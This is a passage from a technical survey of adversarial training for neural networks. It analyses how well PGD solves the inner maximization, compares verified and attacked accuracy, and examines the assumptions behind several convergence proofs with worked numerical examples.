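Verifiers have improved a great deal, but exact verification is NP-complete, as *E-Globe* (2026) notes, so large networks remain difficult. Many verifiers replace the network by a simpler relaxation and compute an upper bound on the adversary's success. Perturbations that PGD finds give a bound on the other side:

$$\text{verified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under PGD}.$$

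*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both ends of this range for 14 networks, with a cap on the Euclidean length of the perturbation and 150 seconds per image. Nine of the networks were trained in a way that limits how fast their outputs can change, and on these the two accuracies differed by at most 2 percentage points. On one MNIST network both were 84.5%, so PGD found a perturbation that caused an error for every image that had one within the cap.

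The gap was wider on the five networks without this kind of training. The table shows the gap with the verifier from *SDP-CROWN* (2025) and with the new one, which also splits hard cases into smaller ones.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Verified, 2025 method | Verified, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98% | 42% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.5% | 33% | 96.5% |
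| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 75.5% | 34.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, first network | 63.5% | 9% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, second network | 53% | 14.5% | 42% |

Better proofs shrank the gap for the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 54.5 points to 14.5, so the older gap was mostly due to a weak verifier. The new method certifies 77% of the images that PGD failed to break. The other 23% could still include many vulnerable images that PGD missed, because no verifier can certify a vulnerable image.

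At the field's annual competition in 2025, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to produce it, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once.

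Agreement about labels does not make the inner error zero. A perturbation that changes the label may not be the worst one, and PGD can underestimate the loss on an image that the network always classifies correctly. Robust training uses the loss itself, so the more relevant test compares values. If a verifier proves that $f$ never exceeds $U$, then

$$\zeta = f^* - f(\hat y) \le U - f(\hat y).$$

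Gradient ascent alone cannot provide an upper bound on the inner error. *E-Globe* provides one by computing a range that contains the worst-case margin between two class scores. It stops when the range is narrow enough or lies entirely on one side of zero, which settles whether a misclassification exists. *SDP-CROWN* warns that any bound based on a convex relaxation must become loose for large enough perturbations. In the experiments of Chiu and colleagues, the average gap between PGD and the certified bounds widens as the limit on perturbation size grows.

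Some verifiers also use gradient ascent to choose the parameters of their bounds. A poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid, whereas poor ascent in an attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

### A local maximum for random networks

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, analyse PGD on a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs. The neurons use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and the loss is the squared error. The weights are random, as they are before training. The perturbation starts at a random point in a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$, and the prediction error must stay between two positive constants throughout the ball.

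Suppose $m$ is at least of order $d^{5/2}$, $\rho$ is below order $1/(\log m)^2$, and the step size $\eta$ is below both order $1/(\log m)^2$ and $\rho^2$. Then, with high probability, PGD takes $O(\eta^{-2})$ steps to reach a point on the surface of the ball within $O(\sqrt\eta)$ of a local maximum. The proof shows that every step inside the ball raises the loss by at least a constant times $\eta$, so PGD soon reaches the surface, where there are no saddles to trap it.

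With all constants set to 1, the theorem of Deng and colleagues would require 17 million neurons and a radius of at most 0.0036 for an MNIST image. Even with the largest permitted step size, the bound would be about 6 billion steps, and it would only guarantee a point within $\rho$ of a local maximum, which is almost no restriction in a ball of radius $\rho$. Guaranteeing a point within a tenth of the radius multiplies the bound by 10,000. Deng and colleagues say their theorem partially explains why PGD is fast in practice, but the bound is much too large to explain a plateau after a few dozen steps.

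The theorem does not compare the local maximum with the global one. On a small ball, however, a simple test can sometimes show that they are the same. Let $f$ be $\ell$-smooth, and suppose that ascent stops at $\hat y$ on the surface, where the gradient points straight outward, so that $\nabla f(\hat y) = \lambda \hat y$. If the gradient's length is at least $\ell\rho$, then $\lambda \ge \ell$, and every $y$ in the ball satisfies

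$$f(y) \le f(\hat y) + \lambda\langle \hat y,\, y - \hat y\rangle + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|y - \hat y\|^2 = f(\hat y) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(\|y\|^2 - \rho^2\bigr) \le f(\hat y).$$

No point in the ball has a higher value, so $\hat y$ is a global maximum. The parabola $(y + 0.2)^2$ has $\ell\rho = 2$. The true maximum passes the test because the slope there is 2.4, which is above 2, while the spurious maximum fails because the slope there is only 1.6 in size.

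The random networks of Deng and colleagues probably pass this test once the ball is small enough, because the gradient does not shrink with the ball. Trained image classifiers are less likely to pass. With a separate cap on each pixel, every entry of the gradient would have to be at least $\ell\rho$ in size, including those for irrelevant background pixels. ReLU networks also have kinks, so they have no finite $\ell$.

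### A guarantee with a different inner loss

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves a result that also applies to trained weights, but it changes the loss that the adversary maximizes. The label $b$ is 1 or −1, and the margin $s$ is $b$ times the network's output, so the network is wrong when $s$ is negative. In the inner problem, the paper replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, with its reflection about the origin, $-\log(1 + e^{s})$.

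Their reason is that cross-entropy is a convex upper bound on the error count, up to a constant factor, and maximizing an upper bound need not produce an error. The reflected loss is a concave lower bound, but it is always negative, so the bound is trivial. Its concavity matters more, because if the network were linear in its input, the reflected loss would be concave in the perturbation and the standard theory of gradient ascent would apply.

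With two classes, both losses are decreasing functions of the margin $s$, so they have the same maximizers and the same uphill direction, but their slopes differ. At $s = 10$, where the network is confidently right, the slope in $s$ has magnitude 0.000045 for cross-entropy and 0.99995 for the reflected loss.

This difference had a large effect in an experiment on the digits 0 and 1, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2. On a network without adversarial training, PGD with cross-entropy found an error rate of 0.3%, while PGD with the reflected loss found 25.6%. Two methods that use only the signs of the gradient found the same error rate with either loss, as expected if the gradient's length was the problem.

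The theorem covers two-layer networks of any width with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Let $p^*$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label under a sufficiently harmful perturbation, and $\hat p$ the corresponding probability for the best of $K$ PGD iterates. With small enough steps,

$$p^* \le 2\hat p + \frac{4\rho^2}{\eta K}.$$

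The last term shrinks like $1/K$, but the factor of 2 remains. If $p^* = 0.9$, the inequality guarantees only that $\hat p$ approaches 0.45 or more, and at 0.45 the image is still classified correctly. A stronger intermediate inequality in the proof guarantees a misclassification after enough steps if $p^*$ exceeds about 0.854.

"Sufficiently harmful" is a demanding condition. After the hidden weights are scaled to total length 1, the perturbation must push the margin to $-\beta$ or below, with

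$$\beta \ge 2\rho(1-\alpha)\,c\sqrt m ,$$

where $c$ is the size of each output weight. But the output of such a network can change by at most $\rho c\sqrt m$ over a distance $\rho$. For an image that the network initially gets right, $\beta$ therefore cannot exceed $\rho c\sqrt m$, and the condition can hold only if $\alpha \ge 1/2$. The proof also bounds the distance between two points in the ball by its radius instead of its diameter, and correcting this raises the threshold to 3/4. Ordinary ReLU units have $\alpha = 0$. For the images that matter most, the guarantee thus applies only to networks that are fairly close to linear.

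The choice of loss also matters when there are more than two classes, because the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy may not cause an error even when another allowed perturbation does. In one of Mianjy and Arora's examples, a classifier gives scores of 3, 2 and 1 to three classes, the first of which is correct. The adversary can change each score by at most just under 0.51, and the vector of changes can have length at most 0.7078. Changing the scores to 2.499, 2.5 and 1 produces an error. But cross-entropy is highest near 2.49, 2.475 and 1.124, where the classifier is still right, because raising the third class's score also increases cross-entropy. Even a perfect maximizer of the loss would miss this error, so some of PGD's misses in the comparison with exact solvers may come from the loss rather than from failed ascent.

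Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, avoid ascent altogether. They point out that PGD has no guarantee of finding the true worst case, and they constrain a one-hidden-layer network so that no allowed perturbation of a training image switches any unit on or off. The output is then linear in the perturbation, with some weight vector $w$. For the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - s)$, the inner maximum has a formula:

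$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - b\,w^\top z + \rho\|w\|_1\bigr),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full cap in the direction that lowers the margin. The inner error is zero, but the constraint excludes many networks, so the method minimizes only an upper bound on the original robust training problem.

### When gradients carry little information

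PGD uses the gradient near an image to find harmful perturbations. For some networks, the loss is almost flat, jagged or random around the inputs, even though a harmful perturbation exists nearby. Ascent then stalls or wanders, and the loss levels off at a low value, as it would for a robust network. The cross-entropy experiment on the digits 0 and 1 is a mild example, since the 0.3% error rate resulted from tiny gradients, not robustness.

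Training can make this worse. The loss that the outer minimization sees is

$$f(x, \hat y) = \Phi(x) - \zeta(x),$$

so it can fall because the true worst case $\Phi$ improves or because the inner error $\zeta$ grows. Mądry and colleagues saw the second effect when they trained networks against a single large ascent step. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that this step produces and had no robustness against PGD. Gowal and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider literature, where many defences targeted one specific adversary, for instance by obscuring gradients, and stronger adversaries easily broke them.

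The low losses of adversarially trained networks in the restart experiment could in principle have the same cause. For the MNIST network, there is evidence against this. Perturbations computed on other networks do not depend on its gradients, and its accuracy under them stayed above 95%, compared with 89.3% under PGD on the network itself. If its gradients had been useless, we would expect PGD to lower its accuracy less than the transferred perturbations did. Verified accuracy is better evidence because a certificate covers every perturbation within the cap, whether or not ascent could find it.

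### Language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an adversary cannot change a token by a small amount. Some defensive training methods therefore use gradient ascent to search for small changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and train the model to behave safely despite these changes. This makes the inner maximization continuous, but most of the perturbed vectors correspond to no real text, and a small ball around one token's vector may contain no other token's vector. The maximum over the ball can therefore be higher or lower than the worst case over real text, and gradient ascent may not even reach that maximum.

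## What convergence proofs for adversarial training assume

In the comparisons with exact solvers, PGD found most of the harmful input perturbations for small networks, but it missed a larger share when the cap on perturbation size was larger. A proof that adversarial training converges must rule out such misses or allow for them. Some proofs change the inner problem so that gradient ascent can solve it. Others assume curvature or accuracy conditions that nobody has established for the networks in use, and a few guarantee robustness only against the attack used in training.

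As before, $x$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the change to a training image $z$, and $\rho$ for the cap on how much each pixel can change.

### Linear classifiers, where the maximum has a formula

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a label $b = \pm 1$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-b\,w^\top(z+y)})$. As with the hinge loss in the previous section, the worst perturbation moves every pixel to its cap:

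$$y^* = -\rho\, b\,\operatorname{sign}(w), \qquad \Phi(w) = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(\rho\|w\|_1 - b\,w^\top z)\bigr).$$

PGD finds this maximum exactly within $2\rho/\eta$ steps from any starting point, because the signs of the gradient never change. If $\eta = \rho/4$, that is eight steps. The inner error is then zero, even though the loss is convex in $y$ and most proofs require it to be concave.

The value function is convex in $w$, so the outer problem is easy too. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) uses the corresponding formula for other limits on the perturbation and proves that gradient descent on the perturbed examples comes within $\varepsilon$ of the robust training loss of any chosen competitor. If the competitor is at distance 1 from the starting weights, this takes $16/\varepsilon^2$ steps when the perturbation's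 Euclidean length is limited and $16d/\varepsilon^2$ when the change to each pixel is capped, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 784$, that is 1,600 steps and about 1.25 million. The rate is sublinear even though the inner problem contributes no error.

A low robust loss does not guarantee an equally low error rate. If the best linear classifier has a robust error of 1%, Zou and colleagues prove that adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations and a convex loss reaches a robust error at most on the order of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their result requires a well-spread data distribution, such as a Gaussian.

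Two papers from 2026 analyse the outer training in more detail. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* studies logistic regression with perturbations of bounded size. Its proof relies on the convexity of the robust loss and uses subgradients instead of gradients, so it doesn't need a max-oracle. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* derives the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions when the adversary's perturbations have bounded Euclidean norm. Its assumptions include a pseudo-Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast certain gradients can vary.

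### A penalty in place of the cap

For deep networks, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the inner problem tractable by changing it. Their adversary may perturb any image by any amount but pays for the distance. With a cost of half the squared distance and a price $\gamma$, the inner problem becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(x) = \max_y\; f(x,y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|y\|^2 .$$

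Duality links this to distributionally robust optimization. Suppose the adversary may replace the data distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance $r$, where the distance is the least average transport cost between the two. The worst expected loss is then the minimum of $\gamma r + \mathbb{E}\,\phi_\gamma(x)$ over all $\gamma \ge 0$. For a fixed $r$, the minimizing $\gamma$ might make the inner maximization intractable, so Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ instead and accept whatever $r$ results.

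Their assumption is that the price exceeds the curvature of the loss:

$$\lambda_{\max}\bigl(\nabla^2_{yy} f(x,y)\bigr) \le \ell < \gamma \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Suppose $f$ has smoothness constant $\ell = 10$ in $y$, and $\gamma = 12$. The curvature of $f$ in $y$ lies between −10 and 10 in every direction. The penalty subtracts 12, so the penalized objective has curvature between −22 and −2. It is therefore strongly concave with $\mu = 2$ and has smoothness constant 22, which gives $\kappa = 22/2 = 11$. Gradient ascent with step size 1/22 reduces the inner error by a factor of 1,000 within 73 steps from any starting point.

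The drawback is that the perturbations stay short. At the maximizer the gradient of the loss balances the penalty, so

$$\nabla f(y^*) = \gamma y^*, \qquad \|y^*\| = \frac{\|\nabla f(y^*)\|}{\gamma}.$$

If the gradient's length is at most $G$, the perturbation's length is at most $G/\gamma$. Because $\gamma$ must exceed $\ell$, the perturbation is always shorter than $G/\ell$. The table uses $\ell = 10$ and $G = 1$.

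| Price $\gamma$ | Condition number | Steps to cut the inner error by 1,000 | Longest possible perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 18 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 11 | 73 | 0.083 |
| 10.1 | 201 | about 1,385 | 0.099 |
| 10 or less | no guarantee | no guarantee | |

Lowering $\gamma$ from 12 to 10.1 multiplies the number of steps by 19 but raises the length limit by only 19%. A one-dimensional loss with these constants is $f(y) = 0.1\sin(10y)$, which peaks at 0.1 when $y = 0.157$. With $\gamma = 12$, the adversary stops at $y = 0.066$, where the loss is 0.061. Even with $\gamma$ barely above 10, it gets no further than $y = 0.074$.

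The maximizer $y^*$ is also the worst perturbation in the Euclidean ball of radius $\|y^*\|$, because no perturbation in that ball has a larger penalty, so any with a higher loss would beat $y^*$. The method therefore solves a problem with a hard ball constraint, but the loss determines the radius, which differs from image to image. A cap of 0.3 on each of MNIST's 784 pixels allows perturbations of length 8.4. For the ball to include perturbations that long, the loss gradient at the worst point would have to be longer than $8.4\,\ell$. This is essentially the previous section's test for a global maximum on a ball, and trained image classifiers are unlikely to pass it at such radii.

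Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the assumption approximately by computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training point. This check is only partial, because the curvature could still exceed $\gamma$ between the data point and the maximizer, and it changes with the weights. ReLU networks have no finite $\ell$, and the paper proves that finding their worst-case perturbations is NP-hard, so the method needs smooth activations such as sigmoids or exponential linear units.

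For networks that satisfy the assumption, the convergence theorem holds, and the average squared gradient of the penalized robust loss falls like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ outer steps, down to a floor of $2\ell_{xy}^2\zeta/(\gamma-\ell)$. Here $\ell_{xy}$ bounds how fast the gradient in the weights changes with $y$. If $\ell_{xy}$ is also 10, the floor is $100\,\zeta$. Keeping the floor at 0.0001 then requires an inner error $\zeta$ of one millionth, which ascent reaches from a gap of 1 in 145 steps. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as training without an adversary, about the same as other adversarial training methods.

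*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* changes the inner problem differently, by letting the adversary choose a probability distribution over perturbations. The expected loss is linear in this distribution, so duality can hold even when the loss is nonconcave. The proof exchanges the maximization with the average over the data, shows that strong duality holds for each data point, and solves the dual problem in closed form. Training against the solution still requires sampling from it, which can be hard if high-loss perturbations are rare.

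### A score for the inner solution

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the cap and measure how well PGD has solved the inner problem. Their score is the largest gain that a linear approximation of the loss promises anywhere in the allowed set:

$$c(\hat y) = \max_{|y_i|\le\rho}\,\langle y - \hat y,\, \nabla f(\hat y)\rangle = \rho\,\|\nabla f(\hat y)\|_1 - \langle \hat y, \nabla f(\hat y)\rangle .$$

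This quantity takes one gradient to compute, so a training loop can compute it for every image. On the edge of the allowed set, it is zero once every pixel with a nonzero gradient has moved as far uphill as its cap allows, even if the gradient's length is not zero.

Without further assumptions, a score of zero certifies a stationary point and nothing more. The parabola $(y+0.2)^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1 has a score of zero at its global maximum, at its spurious maximum and at its global minimum. In the 784-pixel average of such parabolas, all $2^{784}$ corners of the allowed set score zero, while their inner errors range from 0 to 0.8. If $f$ is $\ell$-smooth, the score does limit the gain from any other allowed point:

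$$f(y) \le f(\hat y) + c(\hat y) + \frac{\ell}{2}\|y - \hat y\|^2 .$$

But with a cap of 0.3 per pixel, two allowed perturbations of an MNIST image can be a Euclidean distance of 16.8 apart. The last term then reaches $141\,\ell$, so the bound is useful only close to $\hat y$.

Concavity would turn the score into a bound on the inner error. A concave function never rises above its linear approximation, so $\zeta \le c(\hat y)$. Strong concavity also limits the distance to the maximizer. Applying its inequality once from $\hat y$ and once from $y^*$ gives

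$$f(y^*) \le f(\hat y) + c(\hat y) - \frac{\mu}{2}\|y^*-\hat y\|^2, \qquad f(\hat y) \le f(y^*) - \frac{\mu}{2}\|y^*-\hat y\|^2,$$

and adding the two gives $\|y^* - \hat y\|^2 \le c(\hat y)/\mu$. The error in the outer gradient is then at most $\ell_{xy}\sqrt{c(\hat y)/\mu}$.

Wang and colleagues computed the score while training an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs (passes through the data), with ten PGD steps per image. Scores were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD came closer to stationarity early in training. They then replaced PGD with a single large ascent step for the first 20 epochs. This made the final network more robust and raised the share of late-stage perturbations that scored below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. They concluded that accurate inner solutions matter late in training but are unnecessary early on, when they can even do harm.

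Their dynamic method builds on this by stopping the ascent on each image once its score falls below a threshold. The threshold shrinks linearly to zero over the first 100 epochs. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly. The last column gives the results for an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which maximizes a different loss.

| Network | Training | No attack | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
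|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers | standard PGD | 97.61 | 90.62 | 91.03 |
| MNIST, four layers | dynamic | 97.96 | 91.27 | 91.47 |
| CIFAR-10, eight layers | standard PGD | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| CIFAR-10, eight layers | dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | standard PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The gains are modest, about one to two percentage points on the strongest attack against each CIFAR-10 network. For the standard eight-layer network, the Carlini–Wagner attack broke at least 3.7% of the test images that PGD had failed to break, so PGD had not found the worst cases for those images.

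The score can never exceed $2\rho\|\nabla f(\hat y)\|_1$, so it is always low when the gradient is small. Low scores at epoch 10 may therefore partly reflect a flatter loss rather than better ascent, which weakens the comparison between epochs. For the same reason, a network that is vulnerable to attack but has tiny gradients would get an excellent score.

### Strong concavity under a cap

To prove that the whole of training converges, Wang and colleagues assume that $f$ is strongly concave in $y$ throughout the allowed set of every training image. Wherever second derivatives exist, this means

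$$\lambda_{\max}\bigl(\nabla^2_{yy} f(x,y)\bigr) \le -\mu < 0 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and all } |y_i| \le \rho .$$

The condition is called local, but it has to hold at every allowed perturbation. If it holds and every score is at most $c$, the average squared gradient of the robust loss falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ to a floor of $2\ell_{xy}^2c/\mu$. With $\ell_{xy} = 10$, $\mu = 2$ and $c = 0.1$, the floor is 10. The dynamic method brought just over 40% of late-stage perturbations below a score of 0.1.

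Nobody can verify at every point that the loss is strongly concave in $y$, but one point with positive curvature is enough to refute the assumption. It fails for the linear classifier, whose cross-entropy loss is convex in $y$. It also fails for every ReLU network with this loss. Such a network divides the space of images into regions where its outputs are linear in the pixels, and cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so the loss is convex in $y$ on each region and cannot be strongly concave there.

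The restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues is also evidence against strong concavity, because they found many separate maxima around one image, and a strongly concave loss can have only one.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing the link that Sinha and colleagues draw between robust and distributionally robust optimization. In that link, the penalized objective $f - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|y\|^2$ is strongly concave. But Wang and colleagues' theorem is about the capped problem, whose objective is $f$ alone, and capping the pixels does not change the curvature of $f$.

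Later proofs took over the assumption along with this defence. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, analyse a method that saves computation by updating the perturbation $n$ times through the first layer only, before recomputing the gradients of the later layers. It repeats this $m$ times per image. Their bound on the squared inner gradient has the form

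$$D\,\ell^2\Bigl(1-\frac{\mu}{\ell}\Bigr)^{mn+1} + C\,(n-1)^2,$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the allowed set and $C$ collects the remaining constants. The first term is the familiar linear rate. The second comes from the outdated gradients, which explains why, for a fixed number of full gradient computations, adding more cheap updates eventually hurt in their experiments too. With $\kappa = 11$, 15 updates shrink the first term's factor only to 0.22.

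The bound also requires the worst perturbation to lie strictly inside the allowed set, because the inner gradient may not be zero on the boundary. For example, $f(y) = y - y^2/2$ with $|y| \le 0.3$ has its maximum at $y = 0.3$, where the gradient is 0.7, and more steps by the adversary do not reduce it. Perturbations usually end up on the boundary, so the bound does not cover the usual case.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, also assume strong concavity. Their method takes a few large ascent steps per image early on and more, smaller steps later, and it reached similar or better robustness in a third to a half of the usual time. The bound in their theorem has a floor proportional to $\delta^2$, with $\delta$ defined as the largest distance between a perturbed image and the original. This definition cannot be right as written, because an attack that left every image unchanged would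 have $\delta = 0$ and therefore no floor. For the proof to work, $\delta$ must be the distance between the perturbed image and the worst-case one, which nobody can measure. The speed-up is a useful experimental result, but the theorem does not explain it.

### An accurate maximizer at every step

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, spread adversarial training on ImageNet over 36 graphics processors. Their convergence theorem covers several complications of large-scale training, including compressed gradients and a separate learning rate for each layer. For the inner problem it assumes strong concavity, which they say they need to keep the analysis tractable, and an $\varepsilon$-accurate maximizer at every step:

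$$\|\nabla_y f(x_t, \hat y_t)\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every image and all } t = 1,\dots,T .$$

The squared gradient of the robust loss then falls like $1/\sqrt T$, up to a term of order $\varepsilon$ and terms for batch size and compression. Here $T$ is the number of weight updates, and the theorem does not give the number of ascent steps each update needs.

A training loop could easily check this inequality, but at a cap the exact worst perturbation can violate it, as in the last example. The paper's appendix instead defines the condition as $\max_y \langle y - y^*, \nabla f(y^*)\rangle \le \varepsilon$, which takes the gradient at the true maximizer. As written, this doesn't restrict $\hat y$, because the left-hand side is zero at any maximizer. The proof uses the stationarity score of Wang and colleagues, which handles caps correctly but bounds the inner error only under concavity.

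In the ImageNet experiments, the adversary took either four PGD steps per image or one large step. Under strong concavity with $\kappa = 11$, four ordinary gradient steps would be guaranteed to remove only 32% of the inner error. Zhang and colleagues do not report $\varepsilon$, but their accuracy figures give indirect evidence about it. They tested six networks with ten PGD steps and then with AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. Accuracy was 2.4 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack, so ten steps missed harmful perturbations on at least that share of the test images, and training had used at most four steps.

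The method still worked well. With four PGD steps, it processed the dataset about three times as fast as training on six processors, and accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 37.5% to 36.0%. The version with a single ascent step also reached 36.0%, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was almost six points lower. Adversarial training evidently can work with a crude inner solver, which the assumption of an accurate maximizer does not explain.

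*GENADA* (2026) trains a generator to attack models of time series. Its convergence proof assumes smoothness in the perturbation, an expressive enough generator and the PL condition. To support the PL assumption, the paper cites results that overparameterized networks often satisfy the condition during training. But those results concern fitting given labels, and a wide generator cannot remove a spurious maximum from the loss of the model it attacks, by the chain-rule argument in the section on wide networks. The paper also describes the PL condition as compatible with multiple local maxima, which is true only if they are all equally high.

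### Convergence against whatever attack training uses

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, assume nothing about how well the adversary maximizes. An attack $A$ is any rule that takes the weights and an image and returns a perturbation:

$$A(x, z) \in \{\,y : |y_i| \le \rho\,\}.$$

The allowed set can have other shapes too. Anyone can check this condition by looking at the output. Let $L_A(x)$ be the average training loss under the attack, and let $\Phi(x)$ now be the average worst-case loss. For a wide enough network, gradient descent on the attacked images satisfies, with high probability,

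$$\min_{t \le T} L_A(x_t) \le \min_{\bar x \in B} \Phi(\bar x) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $B$ is a ball around the random starting weights.

The proof cannot use the PL argument for wide networks, because the attack may jump when the weights change slightly, which makes $L_A$ discontinuous. It borrows from online learning instead, where a learner faces a new loss function in every round. Let $h_t(x)$ be the loss of weights $x$ on the images as the attack perturbed them at step $t$, with the perturbations held fixed. Near its starting point, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so $h_t$ is almost convex. Treating it as exactly convex, each gradient step moves the weights closer to any $\bar x$ that would have had a much lower loss in that round. Summing the squared distances over all steps gives

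$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl(h_t(x_t) - h_t(\bar x)\bigr) \le \frac{\|x_0-\bar x\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $G$ here bounds the gradient in the weights. With a small step size and enough steps, the right-hand side is below $\varepsilon$.

The value $h_t(x_t)$ equals $L_A(x_t)$ because the attack chose its perturbations for the weights $x_t$. At any other weights $\bar x$, the loss under these perturbations is at most the loss under the worst allowed ones, so $h_t(\bar x) \le \Phi(\bar x)$. This inequality is the only step in the proof that uses a property of the attack, and it requires only that the perturbations are allowed.

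That is also why the guarantee is relative to the attack. The theorem bounds $L_A$, which can be far below $\Phi$. It applies even to an attack that returns every image unchanged, but then it guarantees only that ordinary training reaches a loss no worse than the best robust loss plus $\varepsilon$. It is also compatible with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose networks trained against one large ascent step had no robustness against PGD. Gao and colleagues list stronger guarantees against other attacks as future work.

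Since $\Phi(x_t) = L_A(x_t) + \zeta(x_t)$, where $\zeta$ is the average inner error, the theorem implies for its best iterate that

$$\Phi(x_t) \le \min_{\bar x\in B}\Phi(\bar x) + \varepsilon + \zeta(x_t).$$

A claim about the true worst case therefore requires an accurate inner maximum only at the weights that training returns, not at every step. A verifier can sometimes provide that maximum after training. So the max-oracle assumption in other proofs seems stronger than necessary, at least for these networks.

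For a network with $H$ layers and a ball of radius $R$, the proof requires width of order $R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^7$. With $R = 1$, $H = 3$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants set to 1, that is $4 \times 10^{14}$ neurons per layer. Two-layer networks with smooth activations need only $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 neurons for the same values and a million if $R = 10$. In the deep case, the number of outer steps grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is slower than the linear rate of ordinary wide-network training.

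The ball also has to contain a robust network, or the right-hand side of the theorem is large. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists for two-layer networks if the tangent kernel is expressive enough, but the radius required by their proof can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. They also show that a class of models that can fit $n$ points robustly for all labels must have a VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, of order $nd$, whereas order $n\log n$ is enough without robustness.

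### Optimizing against the adversary's algorithm

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, also replace the worst case by what the adversary computes, but they use knowledge of how it computes it. If $A(x)$ is the result of $K$ gradient ascent steps from a starting point that does not depend on $x$, the outer problem becomes the minimization of $g(x) = f(x, A(x))$. Its gradient has two parts:

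$$\nabla g(x) = \nabla_x f(x, A(x)) + DA(x)\,\nabla_y f(x, A(x)),$$

where $DA(x)$ contains the derivatives of the adversary's answer with respect to the weights. Standard adversarial training uses only the first part. At an exact maximum inside the allowed set, $\nabla_y f = 0$ and the second part vanishes, so it matters when the ascent is unfinished.

The function $f(x,y) = xy - y^2/2$ has the value function $\max_y f(x,y) = x^2/2$, whose slope is $x$. One ascent step from $y = 0$ with step size 1/2 gives $A(x) = x/2$. The gradient of $g(x) = f(x, A(x))$ has two parts. The first, which holds $A(x)$ fixed, is $x/2$, and the second, which accounts for how $A(x)$ changes with $x$, is $x/4$. Their sum, $3x/4$, is the exact slope of $g$ and is closer to the slope of the value function than $x/2$ is.

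The assumption is now about the algorithm. For fixed random choices, its output must change smoothly with the weights:

$$\|A(x) - A(x')\| \le G'\|x-x'\|, \qquad \|DA(x) - DA(x')\| \le L'\|x-x'\| .$$

Stochastic gradient descent on $g$ then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps to find a nearly stationary point, without assuming concavity in $y$. Unlike ordinary gradient descent ascent, it does not cycle. The adversary may run several algorithms and keep the best result.

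Fiez and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for gradient ascent on a smooth loss, but the constants depend heavily on the shape of the loss. The table shows their bounds on $G'$ for an ascent step size of $1/\ell$. The last row also sets $\kappa = 11$.

| Loss as a function of $y$ | Bound on $G'$ | 10 ascent steps | 40 ascent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | $2^K$ | 1,024 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ |
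| Concave | $K$ | 10 | 40 |
| Strongly concave | $\kappa$ | 11 | 11 |

The number of outer steps grows with roughly the fourth power of $G'$, so ten ascent steps on a nonconcave loss can lengthen the running time by multiplying the number of outer steps by $10^{12}$. In an MNIST experiment, however, the gradient of $g$ did not grow exponentially with the number of ascent steps, and Fiez and colleagues expect such growth to be rare in practice.

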